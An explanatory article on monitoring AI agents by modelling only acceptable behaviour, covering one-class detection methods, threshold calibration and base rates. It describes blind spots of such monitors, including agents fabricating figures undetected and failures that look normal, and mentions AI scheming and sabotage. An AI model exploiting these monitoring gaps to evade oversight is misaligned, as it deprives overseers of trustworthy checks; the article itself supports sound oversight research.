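# Monitoring AI systems by modelling only acceptable behaviour

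## The assumption and what follows from it

Monitoring by modelling only acceptable behaviour means training a program, called a monitor, on examples of an AI system behaving acceptably, then having it flag whatever departs from them. Acceptable behaviour covers the outputs and actions that the system's overseers would approve if they fully understood them. Everything else is a failure, whether it comes from an accident, an error or the pursuit of a wrong goal. Nobody has to list the failures beforehand, which matters for systems whose worst failures may not have happened yet. But the approach assumes that acceptable cases are much alike, and that failures look different from them and from one another.

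### A monitored agent

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, writing text, calling a tool such as a search function or a database, and reading the result. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a monitor for such agents. At each step the monitor receives a row of numbers (43 in the basic version) that encode the text the agent produced, the model's uncertainty about its words, the action taken, how long the step lasted and whether a tool returned an error. Dubey fitted the monitor only to healthy runs, to predict each row from the rows before it. On a new run, the monitor compares its predictions with the actual rows and keeps a running total of the excess error, so a slow drift adds up even when no single step looks unusual. An alarm goes off when the total crosses a threshold, which Dubey set so that about 5 percent of a separate batch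 of healthy runs would cross it.

Dubey then deliberately made some agents loop, hit a cascade of tool errors, drift off their goal or receive corrupted content. In the example traces, which come from a small Qwen model, the healthy run stays about a hundred times below the threshold, while each injected failure sets off the alarm one step after it begins, even though the monitor contains no description of a loop or a drift. Results were less consistent across nine collections of real runs, where the monitor caught between 48 and 100 percent of loops but at most 20 percent of the cases in which a tool had returned the wrong document. The agents also ran on small or cheap models, well behind the best ones now in use.

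The healthy runs in this example are the *normal class*. The running total is an *anomaly score*, which measures how unusual a case is compared with the normal class. A *one-class method* is any algorithm that learns to produce such a score from the normal class alone. The main alternative is a *supervised detector*, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both acceptable behaviour and failures.

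### The Anna Karenina principle

The usual reason for expecting a one-class method to catch failures that nobody has described is the Anna Karenina principle, the hypothesis that successes are alike while failures differ. The name comes from the first line of Tolstoy's 1877 novel, in which happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Jared Diamond popularised the idea in *Guns, Germs and Steel* (1997), using it to explain why people have domesticated so few wild animals. A suitable species must be easy to feed, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a manageable temper, keep calm when frightened and live in groups with a clear hierarchy. Lacking any one of these traits rules a species out, as with elephants, which grow too slowly, and zebras, which are too fierce. Aristotle had made the general point in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he wrote that there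 are many ways to miss a mark and only one to hit it.

The same reasoning applies to an agent. To total a month's expenses from a company database, an agent must query the right table, read every row, recover from tool errors, keep to the task, avoid repeating itself, take its figures from what the tools returned, add correctly, stay within its permissions, finish the job and report truthfully what it did. Each of these ten conditions is either met or not, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the agent succeeds in only one of them.

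The number of ways to fail, however, doesn't show how often each one occurs. Suppose the agent breaks each of the ten conditions independently in one run out of a hundred. About 9.6 percent of runs then fail, and about 96 percent of those failures break exactly one condition, so ten of the 1,023 ways account for almost all failures. Now suppose the agent queries the wrong table in one run out of five and breaks each of the other nine conditions only once in a thousand runs. About 21 percent of runs then fail, and in about 96 percent of those failures the only mistake is querying the wrong table. All 1,023 ways are still possible, but an overseer reading the failures would mostly see that one mistake.

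The count also depends on how one divides up the conditions. Splitting "add correctly" into two conditions raises the number of possible failures to 2,047 without changing the agent. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate this problem. The paradox shows that "a random chord of a circle" has no definite meaning until one specifies how to pick the chord. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint inside the circle.

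Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make a similar objection about scheming, in which an AI system feigns good behaviour while pursuing its own goals. Some people expect training to produce schemers because many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. Belrose and Pope reply with an example from arithmetic. There are 100 million possible addition problems with pairs of four-digit numbers. Of all the functions that fit a training set of 992 such problems, the share that gets even half of the remaining problems right is too small to compute with ordinary tools. Yet networks trained on the 992 problems generalise to new ones. Training does not pick functions at random, just as an agent does not pick its failures at random. Commenters on the forum post reach a milder view, which seems about right for monitors too, that a count is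 some evidence but becomes weaker the less it reflects the process that produces the cases.

### Good behaviour as a small target

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have their own version of the principle. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argues that human value has several dimensions and that losing a single one can ruin the whole. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except the wish for novelty might replay one optimised experience forever. As with Diamond's zebra, one missing condition is enough to cause failure. Yudkowsky returned to the theme in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book describes human values as a tiny region in the space of possible goals, and current training methods as too imprecise to hit it.

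These arguments concern the goals of very powerful systems and the futures they would bring about, which is a very different matter from whether one expense report looks like another. They also support this kind of monitoring less than they seem to, because good outcomes can be a small fraction of all possible outcomes and still differ greatly from one another. Yudkowsky expects a good future to be full of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, and a bad one to be dull, with the same paperclips everywhere. This is nearly the reverse of Tolstoy's claim that happy families are all alike and unhappy ones differ, although each bad future could be monotonous without resembling other bad futures.

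*IABIED Book Review* describes a counterargument to the book that may be more useful to someone building a monitor than the book's own argument. On this view, human values are a "natural abstraction", a concept on which different learning algorithms converge because it summarises a lot of detail efficiently. If so, acceptable behaviour might have a short description despite its variety, and a monitor that read the right features might find it. The small size of the target does not by itself imply that such a description exists.

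### Four claims

The assumption behind the approach bundles together four claims, and each can be true or false without the others:

- *Compactness*: acceptable behaviour fills a small region of whatever features the monitor measures.
- *Separation*: failures fall outside that region.
- *Scatter*: failures lie far from one another.
- *Stability*: the region stays where it was when the monitor learned it.

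*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the standard mathematical form of compactness, which it calls the concentration assumption. The assumption is that, for a chosen small number α, some bounded region holds at least a share 1 − α of the normal class. If α is 0.05, for example, the region holds at least 95 percent. The smallest such region sets the boundary, and anything outside it counts as an anomaly. Several algorithms exist for finding this region.

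Whether the assumption holds depends on the features the monitor uses. Two good answers to a question may share few words but have nearly the same meaning. For code, a simple feature such as program length can be misleading. *Insights from Benchmarking Frontier Language Models on Web App Code Generation* (2024) compared the lengths of programs that passed their tests with the lengths of those that failed. The successful programs always had the more complicated distribution, with more peaks, while the weaker models' failures clustered around a single length. Program length is a crude measure and those models are old, but to a monitor that used only length, the failures would have looked more alike than the successes.

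The monitor cannot distinguish faulty runs from healthy ones when the fault does not affect what it measures. In one of Dubey's runs, the agent made up a figure but the anomaly score stayed flat, because the steps looked healthy, the tools responded normally and the agent carried on as usual. Further training on healthy runs would not change that score much, since the features do not capture the error.

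The ten-condition example does not show that failures are scattered, though it seems to. Scatter is also hard to measure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by language models tend to fail on the same inputs, which suggests that failures cluster. But counting failures by type can make them look more or less clustered than they are. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) sorted the reasoning errors of twelve models into categories and found that the same category was the most frequent in every model, but most of that agreement came from the classifier that did the sorting.

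Acceptable behaviour did not stay stable in Dubey's experiments when the model underneath the agent changed. A monitor calibrated on a Qwen model and then moved to a Llama model doing the same task with the same tools had an AUROC of 0.527. AUROC is the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random acceptable case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor also flagged 75 percent of the healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy runs of the Llama model, the AUROC rose to 0.885, so acceptable behaviour was as recognisable as before but differed between the two models.

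All four claims are hypotheses about AI systems. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, present separation as a hypothesis and test it. They trained language models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in a prompt and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when other names appeared. They then fitted detectors to the models' internal workings on easy questions with the first set of names, and tested them on harder questions with both sets. The detectors did better than chance on average, and very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

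### What each kind of detector needs

A one-class method needs acceptable behaviour to be compact, separate from failures, and stable over time. Without compactness the boundary encloses nearly everything, without separation it encloses failures, and without stability it ends up in the wrong place as acceptable behaviour shifts. Failures do not need to be scattered, because the method detects them even if they are all identical, as long as they lie outside the boundary.

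The theory does give a role to the assumption that failures are scattered, which may be why people so often take it for a requirement. Write p(x) for how common a case x is among acceptable behaviour and q(x) for how common it is among failures. For any fixed false positive rate (the share of acceptable cases that the monitor flags), the detector that catches the most failures flags the cases where q(x)/p(x) is largest. A one-class method uses no information about q. According to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), many classic methods implicitly assume that failures are spread evenly over all possibilities, which makes q a constant. The ratio is then largest where p is smallest, so flagging the rarest cases is the best policy. When failures cluster, a detector could do better by concentrating on the cluster and ignoring other unusual cases. The one-class boundary still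 works, but it produces more false alarms than necessary.

A supervised detector learns from past failures, so if failures are scattered, it can learn little from them about the next one. Researchers can try to compensate by manufacturing examples. *TrajAD* (2026) does this for agents, whose steps, tool calls and results on a task form an ordered record called a trajectory. The method perturbs model trajectories and completes the damaged versions to get faulty ones, then combines these with normal trajectories. How well this protects against a new failure depends on how closely the manufactured faults resemble it.

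The table assumes that the normal class is compact and stable, and varies only the position of the failures.

| Where the failures lie | One-class method | Supervised detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered outside the normal class | Catches them, including new kinds | Catches those that resemble its labelled examples and tends to miss the rest |
| Clustered outside the normal class | Catches them, but makes no use of the clustering | Catches them, usually with fewer false alarms, once it has examples from the cluster |
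| Inside the normal class | Misses them, unless it also flags many acceptable cases | Catches them only if the labels bring out a difference in the measured features |

In the bottom row, the supervised detector may catch failures that the one-class method misses if those failures form a small pocket within the region of acceptable behaviour, because labels can mark out the pocket. If failures and acceptable cases have identical features, labels don't help, and the monitor needs other information. Dubey added a fixed check for invented figures, which uses the tool results an agent received to recompute the total it reports. The check caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey provoked, but writing it required knowing beforehand that agents sometimes invent figures.

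## Fitting a boundary around normal behaviour

A one-class method starts from a table with one row for each acceptable case and one column for each feature, such as the 43 numbers in Dubey's basic monitor. Such methods differ clearly in what they treat as unusual. Hayashi, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-classification of one-class classification models using ranking correlation and nearest neighbor*, trained each of four common methods on a hundred small samples of normal network traffic and had every resulting model rank the same few thousand connections from most to least normal. Given only the rankings, a simple classifier identified the method behind each one without a mistake.

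### Distance from a centre

The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, needs two things from the normal class. One is the mean m of the features. The other is the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The score of a new case x is

D(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)]

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. With several, the Σ⁻¹ term accounts for correlations between them. Suppose a monitor records the length and duration of each step an agent takes, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A long, slow step at (2, 2) scores about 2.1, while an equally long but unusually fast step at (2, −2) scores about 8.9 because that combination is rare.

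Cases with equal scores lie on an ellipsoid, so the method suits a normal class that forms one roughly elliptical cloud. If acceptable behaviour forms two separate clouds, the mean may fall in the empty space between them, and a case there would be scored as perfectly normal. A Gaussian mixture model avoids this by fitting several elliptical clouds and scoring each case by its density under the whole mixture. Both methods need plenty of data to estimate the covariances. With 43 features, Σ has 946 separate entries, and its estimate has no inverse if there are fewer cases than features.

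### Curved boundaries

The one-class support vector machine can draw boundaries of almost any shape. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, set out to find a simple region that a new normal case would fall outside with a probability fixed in advance. Besides the features, the method needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel implicitly places each case at a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. There the algorithm looks for a flat surface that separates the normal cases from the origin by as wide a margin as possible, so the origin serves as a stand-in for everything abnormal. It solves

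minimise ½‖w‖² − b + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here n is the number of training cases, w and b fix the direction and position of the surface, and ξᵢ measures how far training case i falls on the wrong side. The user sets ν, a number between 0 and 1 that caps the share of training cases left outside. Back in the original features, the solution has the form

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − b

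Only the support vectors, the training cases on or beyond the boundary, have nonzero weights αᵢ. So f(x) adds up a new case's similarities to these few cases, weighted by αᵢ, and compares the total with b. It is positive inside the region and negative outside, so −f(x) can serve as the anomaly score.

The boundary's shape depends heavily on γ. A small value gives one smooth region, while a very large one gives a separate region around each training case. Tax and Duin (2001) explain why choosing a value is hard. In ordinary classification, examples on both sides constrain the boundary. With one class, only the inner side has data, so nothing indicates how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction.

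Support vector data description replaces the flat surface with a sphere. As Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, present it, a good description covers the normal data without enclosing superfluous space. The algorithm therefore looks for the smallest sphere, with centre a and radius R, that holds most of the cases:

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

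The constant C sets the penalty for leaving cases outside the sphere, and the score is the squared distance from the centre minus R². Without a kernel, the method suits a normal class that spreads about equally in all directions. With a Gaussian kernel, the boundary can bend, and the method becomes equivalent to the one-class support vector machine. It can also use any known failures to tighten the sphere.

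### Isolation and local density

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a case from the rest. To build one tree, the algorithm picks a feature at random, picks a random value between the feature's minimum and maximum, and divides the cases at that value. It then cuts each part again in the same way until every case sits alone. Suppose nine steps took between 1 and 2 seconds each and a tenth took 11 seconds. A first cut on duration falls somewhere between 1 and 11 seconds, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of isolating the slow step, while the ordinary steps usually take several cuts to separate. Peleg, Raytan and Borenstein (2025), in *KADAIF*, describe how the method turns this into a score:

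s(x) = 2^(−E[d(x)]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2[H(n − 1) − (n − 1)/n]

E[d(x)] is the average depth, over many trees, at which x ends up alone. The term c(n) is the average depth for an arbitrary case in a set of n, and H(n − 1) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). In trees built from 256 cases, c(n) is about 10.2. A case that takes an average of 10.2 cuts to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76.

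This method suits a normal class with many features on different scales, when the anomalies take extreme values on at least one of them. It works poorly on the long but unusually fast step, because each cut uses only one feature and the step's length and duration are each fairly ordinary. Peleg and colleagues modified the forest for data on gut bacteria, where changes often involve many species at once. Their version picks a random group of features, combines them into a few new axes and cuts along one of these. They planted samples from a different group in pools of 50, and their version detected these better than the standard forest in almost every test.

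The local outlier factor, which dates from 2000, compares the density around a case with the density around its neighbours. The algorithm stores the normal cases and finds the k nearest to x. For each neighbour o, it takes the distance from x to o, or the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger, which stops very small distances from distorting the result. The density at x is 1 divided by the average of these k distances. The score is then

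LOF(x) = average density at the k neighbours / density at x

A score near 1 means that x's surroundings are about as crowded as those of its neighbours, and a high score means that x is more isolated than they are. This suits a normal class whose clusters differ in density. For example, an agent might do routine lookups, which lie about 0.1 apart in the feature space, and open-ended research tasks, which lie about 10 apart. A new case 2 away from the nearest lookups scores about 20, while one 10 away from the nearest research tasks scores about 1, because that is the usual spacing there. However, the method relies on distances, and Peleg and colleagues note that distances and neighbourhoods become less informative when data have many features and most values are zero.

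### Errors on a learned task

Reconstruction error measures how badly a model reproduces a case after compressing it. The usual model is an autoencoder, a neural network whose first half compresses the features x into a shorter list of numbers and whose second half produces an approximation x̂ from that list. Training on the normal class minimises the sum of ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖², and the score of a new case is ‖x − x̂‖². This suits a normal class that lies near a thin surface, where fewer numbers than features can describe each case. For example, if a log records the tokens an agent reads, the tokens it writes and their total, two numbers are enough to describe a correct entry, and an autoencoder trained on correct entries will fail to reproduce one whose total is wrong.

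However, an autoencoder may rebuild failures as well as it rebuilds normal behaviour. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Review for One-class Classification*, call its results unsatisfactory for this reason and say that its many variants have not helped much. They got better results by training a network to turn every normal image into one fixed picture, a task that carries over less easily to abnormal images. But the results varied with the picture they chose.

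In principle, a monitor can use any task that a model trained on the normal class does worse on failures. Dubey's monitor predicts the next row of features. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, apply reconstruction to agents. They represent each step t by a vector hₜ taken from inside a language model, and train a small network on successful runs to reproduce the path of these vectors. The score of a step is ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖², where ĥₜ is the reproduced vector. The simplest version of such a model would determine the entire path from the opening query, but an agent can often succeed by several routes. Yeh and colleagues therefore use the observed steps to guide the reconstruction as it proceeds. This accommodates varied successes, but it also gives the model some information about the mistakes it is supposed to reproduce badly, so it could reproduce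 them too well, as an autoencoder can.

### Failures that differ only in spread

Suppose acceptable cases have d independent features, each following a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Failures have the same means, but each feature has standard deviation 2. The two groups share a centre, so there is no *location shift* between them. They differ only in *dispersion*, or how far their members lie from that centre. A classifier that assigns each case to the group with the nearer centre therefore cannot tell them apart.

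Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for acceptable cases and 2 for failures. The Mahalanobis distance D is then the ordinary distance from the origin. With two features, the probability that D² exceeds a cut-off t is e^(−t/2) for an acceptable case and e^(−t/8) for a failure. A false positive rate of 1 percent requires t = 9.21, which catches 0.01^(1/4), or about 32 percent, of the failures. With ten features, the same false positive rate requires a cut-off of 23.2, and the monitor catches about 83 percent. Detection improves because the average of D² over d features is d for acceptable cases and 4d for failures, so the gap grows in proportion to d, while the standard deviation of D² for acceptable cases, √(2d), grows more slowly.

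Extra features help only if they differ between the two groups. If only two of the ten features have the wider spread and the other eight follow the same distribution in both groups, the monitor catches about 17 percent of failures, roughly half as many as it would if it used those two features alone.

If the failures instead have half the normal spread, they crowd around the centre. An agent that has stopped working and returns the same average-looking reply to every request might produce cases like this. With two features, the AUROC falls to 0.2, which is worse than chance, because failures usually score as more normal than acceptable cases do. The other methods also tend to score these failures as normal, because the centre lies deep inside a support vector boundary, takes many cuts to isolate and is as dense as its surroundings.

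The table gives the share of failures caught when the monitor flags 1 percent of acceptable cases. The last column is for a monitor that reverses the usual rule by flagging the cases nearest the centre.

| Number of features | Twice the normal spread, flagging the farthest cases | Half the normal spread, flagging the farthest cases | Half the normal spread, flagging the nearest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
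| 1 | 20% | 1 in 4 million | 2% |
| 2 | 32% | 1 in 100 million | 4% |
| 10 | 83% | 1 in 700 trillion | 58% |

Labelled failures would help in only one of these two situations. When failures have twice the spread, the ratio of their density to that of acceptable cases is proportional to exp(3‖x‖²/8), which rises with distance from the centre. The best possible detector therefore flags the farthest cases, as the Mahalanobis distance does without labels. When failures have half the spread, the ratio is proportional to exp(−3‖x‖²/2), which falls with distance, so the best detector flags a ball around the centre. Data on acceptable cases alone cannot determine which situation applies.

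### The assumed background

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, prove a result that explains why the same method can be ideal for one kind of failure and useless for another. They define x as an anomaly when the density h(x) of normal data is at or below some level ρ. Because a density always needs a reference, h(x) measures how common x is in the normal class relative to a background distribution μ, which the user has to supply.

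Suppose someone mixes normal cases with random draws from μ, in the proportion 1 to ρ, and asks a classifier to tell them apart. The probability that a case x from this mixture is normal is

η(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + ρ)

This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) exceeds ρ. So the rule "flag wherever the density is at or below ρ" is the same as the best possible classifier between the normal class and the background. Flagging low-density regions therefore amounts to treating failures as if they came from μ. The error rate of a classifier on this mixture is

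(share of normal cases flagged + ρ × share of background accepted) / (1 + ρ)

Steinwart and colleagues show that a method converges to the correct region exactly when its error converges to the minimum. A developer with no examples of failure can therefore compare monitors using only held-out acceptable cases and draws from μ. The result also justifies the common practice of training an ordinary classifier against artificial anomalies, provided the anomalies come from the intended background. *TrajAD* creates damaged trajectories, which are a more deliberate choice of background than random noise.

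Many classic methods assume that failures are spread evenly, as a uniform background. Steinwart and colleagues count Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates among them. But whether a background is uniform depends on how each quantity is measured. Suppose the logarithm of a step's duration in seconds follows a standard Gaussian, so that the typical step takes 1 second. If the monitor measures duration in seconds, a step of 0.05 seconds has about four times the density of a step of 5 seconds and so looks more normal. If it measures the logarithm, the 5-second step has about 24 times the density of the 0.05-second step. The agent's steps are the same in both cases, but the order reverses because the background changes from uniform over seconds to uniform over their logarithms.

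*Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* praises boundary methods for learning from normal data "without strong distributional assumptions". They do assume little about the shape of the normal class. But preferring the smallest sphere around that class makes sense only for a suitable distribution of failures, such as a uniform one, where any extra volume lets in more failures.

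Every anomaly score is the best detector for some kind of failure. Suppose a(x) is a positive score with a finite average over acceptable cases, whose density is p(x). If failures have a density proportional to p(x)a(x), the ratio of failure density to acceptable density is proportional to a(x), so flagging the highest scores is the best policy. Choosing a one-class method therefore means guessing, usually without noticing, what the failures will look like.

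### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

This problem surprised researchers when they began to use neural networks that model the density of images, because they expected such networks to assign low likelihoods to unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to those of animals and vehicles.

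The same thing happens in the Gaussian example with half the spread. With 3,072 features, as many as there are numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the average log density of the failures exceeds that of acceptable cases by 3d/8, or 1,152, even though the model describes the acceptable cases perfectly. Density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that nearly all acceptable cases lie in a thin shell about 55 units away. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the images of house numbers, whose pixel values have roughly the same average as those of the training photographs but vary less.

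One response, from Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. This catches failures near the centre of the shell but misses those bunched together on one side of the shell, where the likelihood is ordinary. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren and colleagues (2019) instead trained a second model on corrupted copies of the training data to capture general background patterns. They scored each case by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods, in effect replacing the uniform background with one they had chosen.

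More accurate density models would not remove the problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) makes this point using changes of coordinates, which can reorder densities just as switching from seconds to logarithms does. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining likelihood with an estimate of how many directions the model's data can vary in around a given case. A simple image may have a very high density yet lie in a region so thin that the model almost never generates anything like it. The method flags such cases as well as those with low likelihood.

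### How the methods compare now

In the *Critical Review*, a 2026 journal article, Hayashi and colleagues are sceptical about learning from one class alone. They examined the leading results on a benchmark in which a method is trained on one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and tested on whether it flags the other nine. As of April 2024, none of the top nine entries had learned from one class only. They used networks pretrained on many kinds of image, or outlier exposure, which means training with real images from another dataset as examples of anomalies. The top entry had an AUROC of 0.996, while the best entry that the reviewers accepted as a genuine one-class method came tenth, with 0.943.

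Hayashi and colleagues conclude that pure one-class methods do not have a promising future in applications, because practitioners now have several ways to bring in information about other classes. They see little left to discover in one-class methods for tabular data, and expect progress to come from better training tasks. However, they report that one-class methods often beat supervised ones at detecting faults and damage, and they think the methods could keep improving at detecting classes that do not exist yet.

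The benchmark probably makes outside information look more useful than it would be against a new kind of failure, because its "unknown" categories are things like ships, dogs and lorries, which are common in large image collections. Still, the result is what one would expect from Steinwart and colleagues' theory, since real images make a more realistic background than uniform noise. Hayashi and colleagues also cite experiments in which a small number of outlier images was enough for a high AUROC, so overseers who have a few recorded failures would be wise to use them.

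The reviewers want to exclude pretrained networks from one-class comparisons, although they accept that this makes no difference to someone who only wants to catch anomalies. By their standard, a monitor that reads a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) would not be a pure one-class method, even if its developers fitted the boundary only to acceptable behaviour. The model has already learned from varied text, and its features may separate good behaviour from bad in ways it could not have learned from examples of acceptable behaviour alone.

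## Thresholds, false alarms and changing baselines

A monitor raises an alarm when an anomaly score crosses a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more failures but also flags more acceptable cases. Developers of a one-class monitor may have no failures to test it on, so they have to set the cut-off using acceptable cases alone, as Dubey did. Conformal calibration is a procedure for doing this with a guarantee.

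### Setting the cut-off

The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold out n acceptable cases and train the monitor on the others.
2. Score the held-out cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the false positive rate to aim for, and use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. Flag every new case that scores above it.

With 999 held-out cases and α = 0.01, the cut-off is the 990th-lowest score. A new acceptable case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places lie above the cut-off, so the monitor flags the case with a probability of 1 percent (ties can only lower this). This holds for any distribution of scores, whether they come from an isolation forest or a Mahalanobis distance. But the held-out cases must not come from the monitor's training data, because those cases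 tend to score too low and would make the cut-off too low.

The 1 percent false positive rate is an average over all the batches the developers might have held out. For any one batch of 999, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 percent. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, derive a stronger guarantee, which bounds the false positive rate for the batch actually held out, at every possible cut-off. The choice of batch can matter a lot in practice. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reran two systems with ten different random samples for setting the threshold. On the harder datasets, changing the sample could shift both the share of attacks caught and the number of false alerts.

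Achieving a low false positive rate also requires a lot of data. A target of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 held-out cases, and a target of 0.001 percent requires at least 99,999. Steps from the same run resemble one another, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand separate cases. Yeh and colleagues calibrate on the steps of about 20 successful runs and accept a target of 20 percent.

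Conformal calibration does not guarantee that a monitor will catch any particular share of failures. A monitor that gave every case a random score would meet a 1 percent false-alarm target but catch only 1 percent of failures.

### Detection at low false positive rates

AUROC measures how well the scores separate failures from acceptable cases, but it averages over all cut-offs, including ones that flag half of all acceptable behaviour. Suppose the scores of both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation. An AUROC of 0.95 then means that the average failure score is 2.33 standard deviations above the average acceptable score. A false positive rate of 1 percent requires a cut-off at that same point, so the monitor catches only 50 percent of failures. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it catches 22 percent. To catch 80 percent at a false positive rate of one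 in 100,000, it would need an AUROC of about 0.99985.

Real detectors show the same gap. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five programs that learn a computer's normal activity from its logs and flag departures from it. In one test, the researchers planted a backdoor on a Windows machine. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.97, flagged one of the 44 malicious items at its default threshold, along with about three harmless ones. Another, with an AUROC of 0.94, flagged 42 of the 44, but also 2,821 harmless items. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) similarly criticises the near-perfect scores reported for such detectors. An operator can't tell from a score alone how often the detector will raise an alarm, or whether its threshold will still work over a longer period.

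### When failures are rare

How many alarms are genuine also depends on the base rate, the share of all monitored cases that are failures. Suppose an AI company monitors a million sessions a day, of which ten are failures, and its monitor catches 80 percent of failures with a false positive rate of 1 percent. It then raises eight true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 800 hours of work a day. In general, if π is the base rate, t the share of failures caught and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

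πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about eight in a million for half of the alarms to be genuine. But if one session in ten were a failure, about 90 percent of the alarms would be genuine with no change to the monitor. A monitor that works well for everyday mistakes may therefore be nearly useless for rare acts of sabotage.

The table applies the Gaussian example, with its AUROC of 0.95, to the same million sessions and ten failures.

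| False positive rate | Share of failures caught | Failures caught per day | False alarms per day | Minimum held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 22% | 2.2 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 8% | 0.8 | 100 | 9,999 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 0.3 | 10 | 99,999 |

### The experience of intrusion detection

Computer security researchers have worked on this approach for about four decades, hoping to catch attacks that nobody has seen before. A well-known early example is *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, by Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996). They monitored sendmail, a program that delivers email, by recording its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. From normal runs they built a database of which calls follow which within a short window. They then scored each new run by the share of its pairs of calls that were not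 in the database. In their example, changing one call in a sequence of eight creates four unknown pairs out of a possible 18, for a score of 22 percent.

Forrest and colleagues found that normal behaviour was very compact. They sent 112 test messages, varying things like length, content and forwarding, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, roughly 0.00005 percent of all possible patterns. With a window of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail scored between 0.3 and 4.2 percent. The test messages scored zero, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had added every mismatch from those messages to the database. They set no threshold and had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use. The score also measured unfamiliarity rather than harm. A loop in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other, which is a nuisance but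 not an attack, scored 1.8 percent, six times the lowest score for an attack.

Base rates soon became the main objection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that produced 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 and 70 percent of intrusions caught, about 58 percent of alarms would be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be genuine, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson took studies of power stations, paper mills and ships to suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The published false alarm rates for anomaly detectors were at least ten times too high, although they came from a single report on two tools. One statistical model of system calls, in a follow-up to Forrest's work,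 came close to what was needed.

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why organisations rarely used anomaly detectors despite extensive research on them. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding things that do not belong. Mistakes in intrusion detection also do more harm than mistakes in, for example, book recommendations, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Normal network traffic varies enormously, and good test data are scarce. Finally, the detector identifies unusual activity, but the analyst still has to work out whether it is dangerous.

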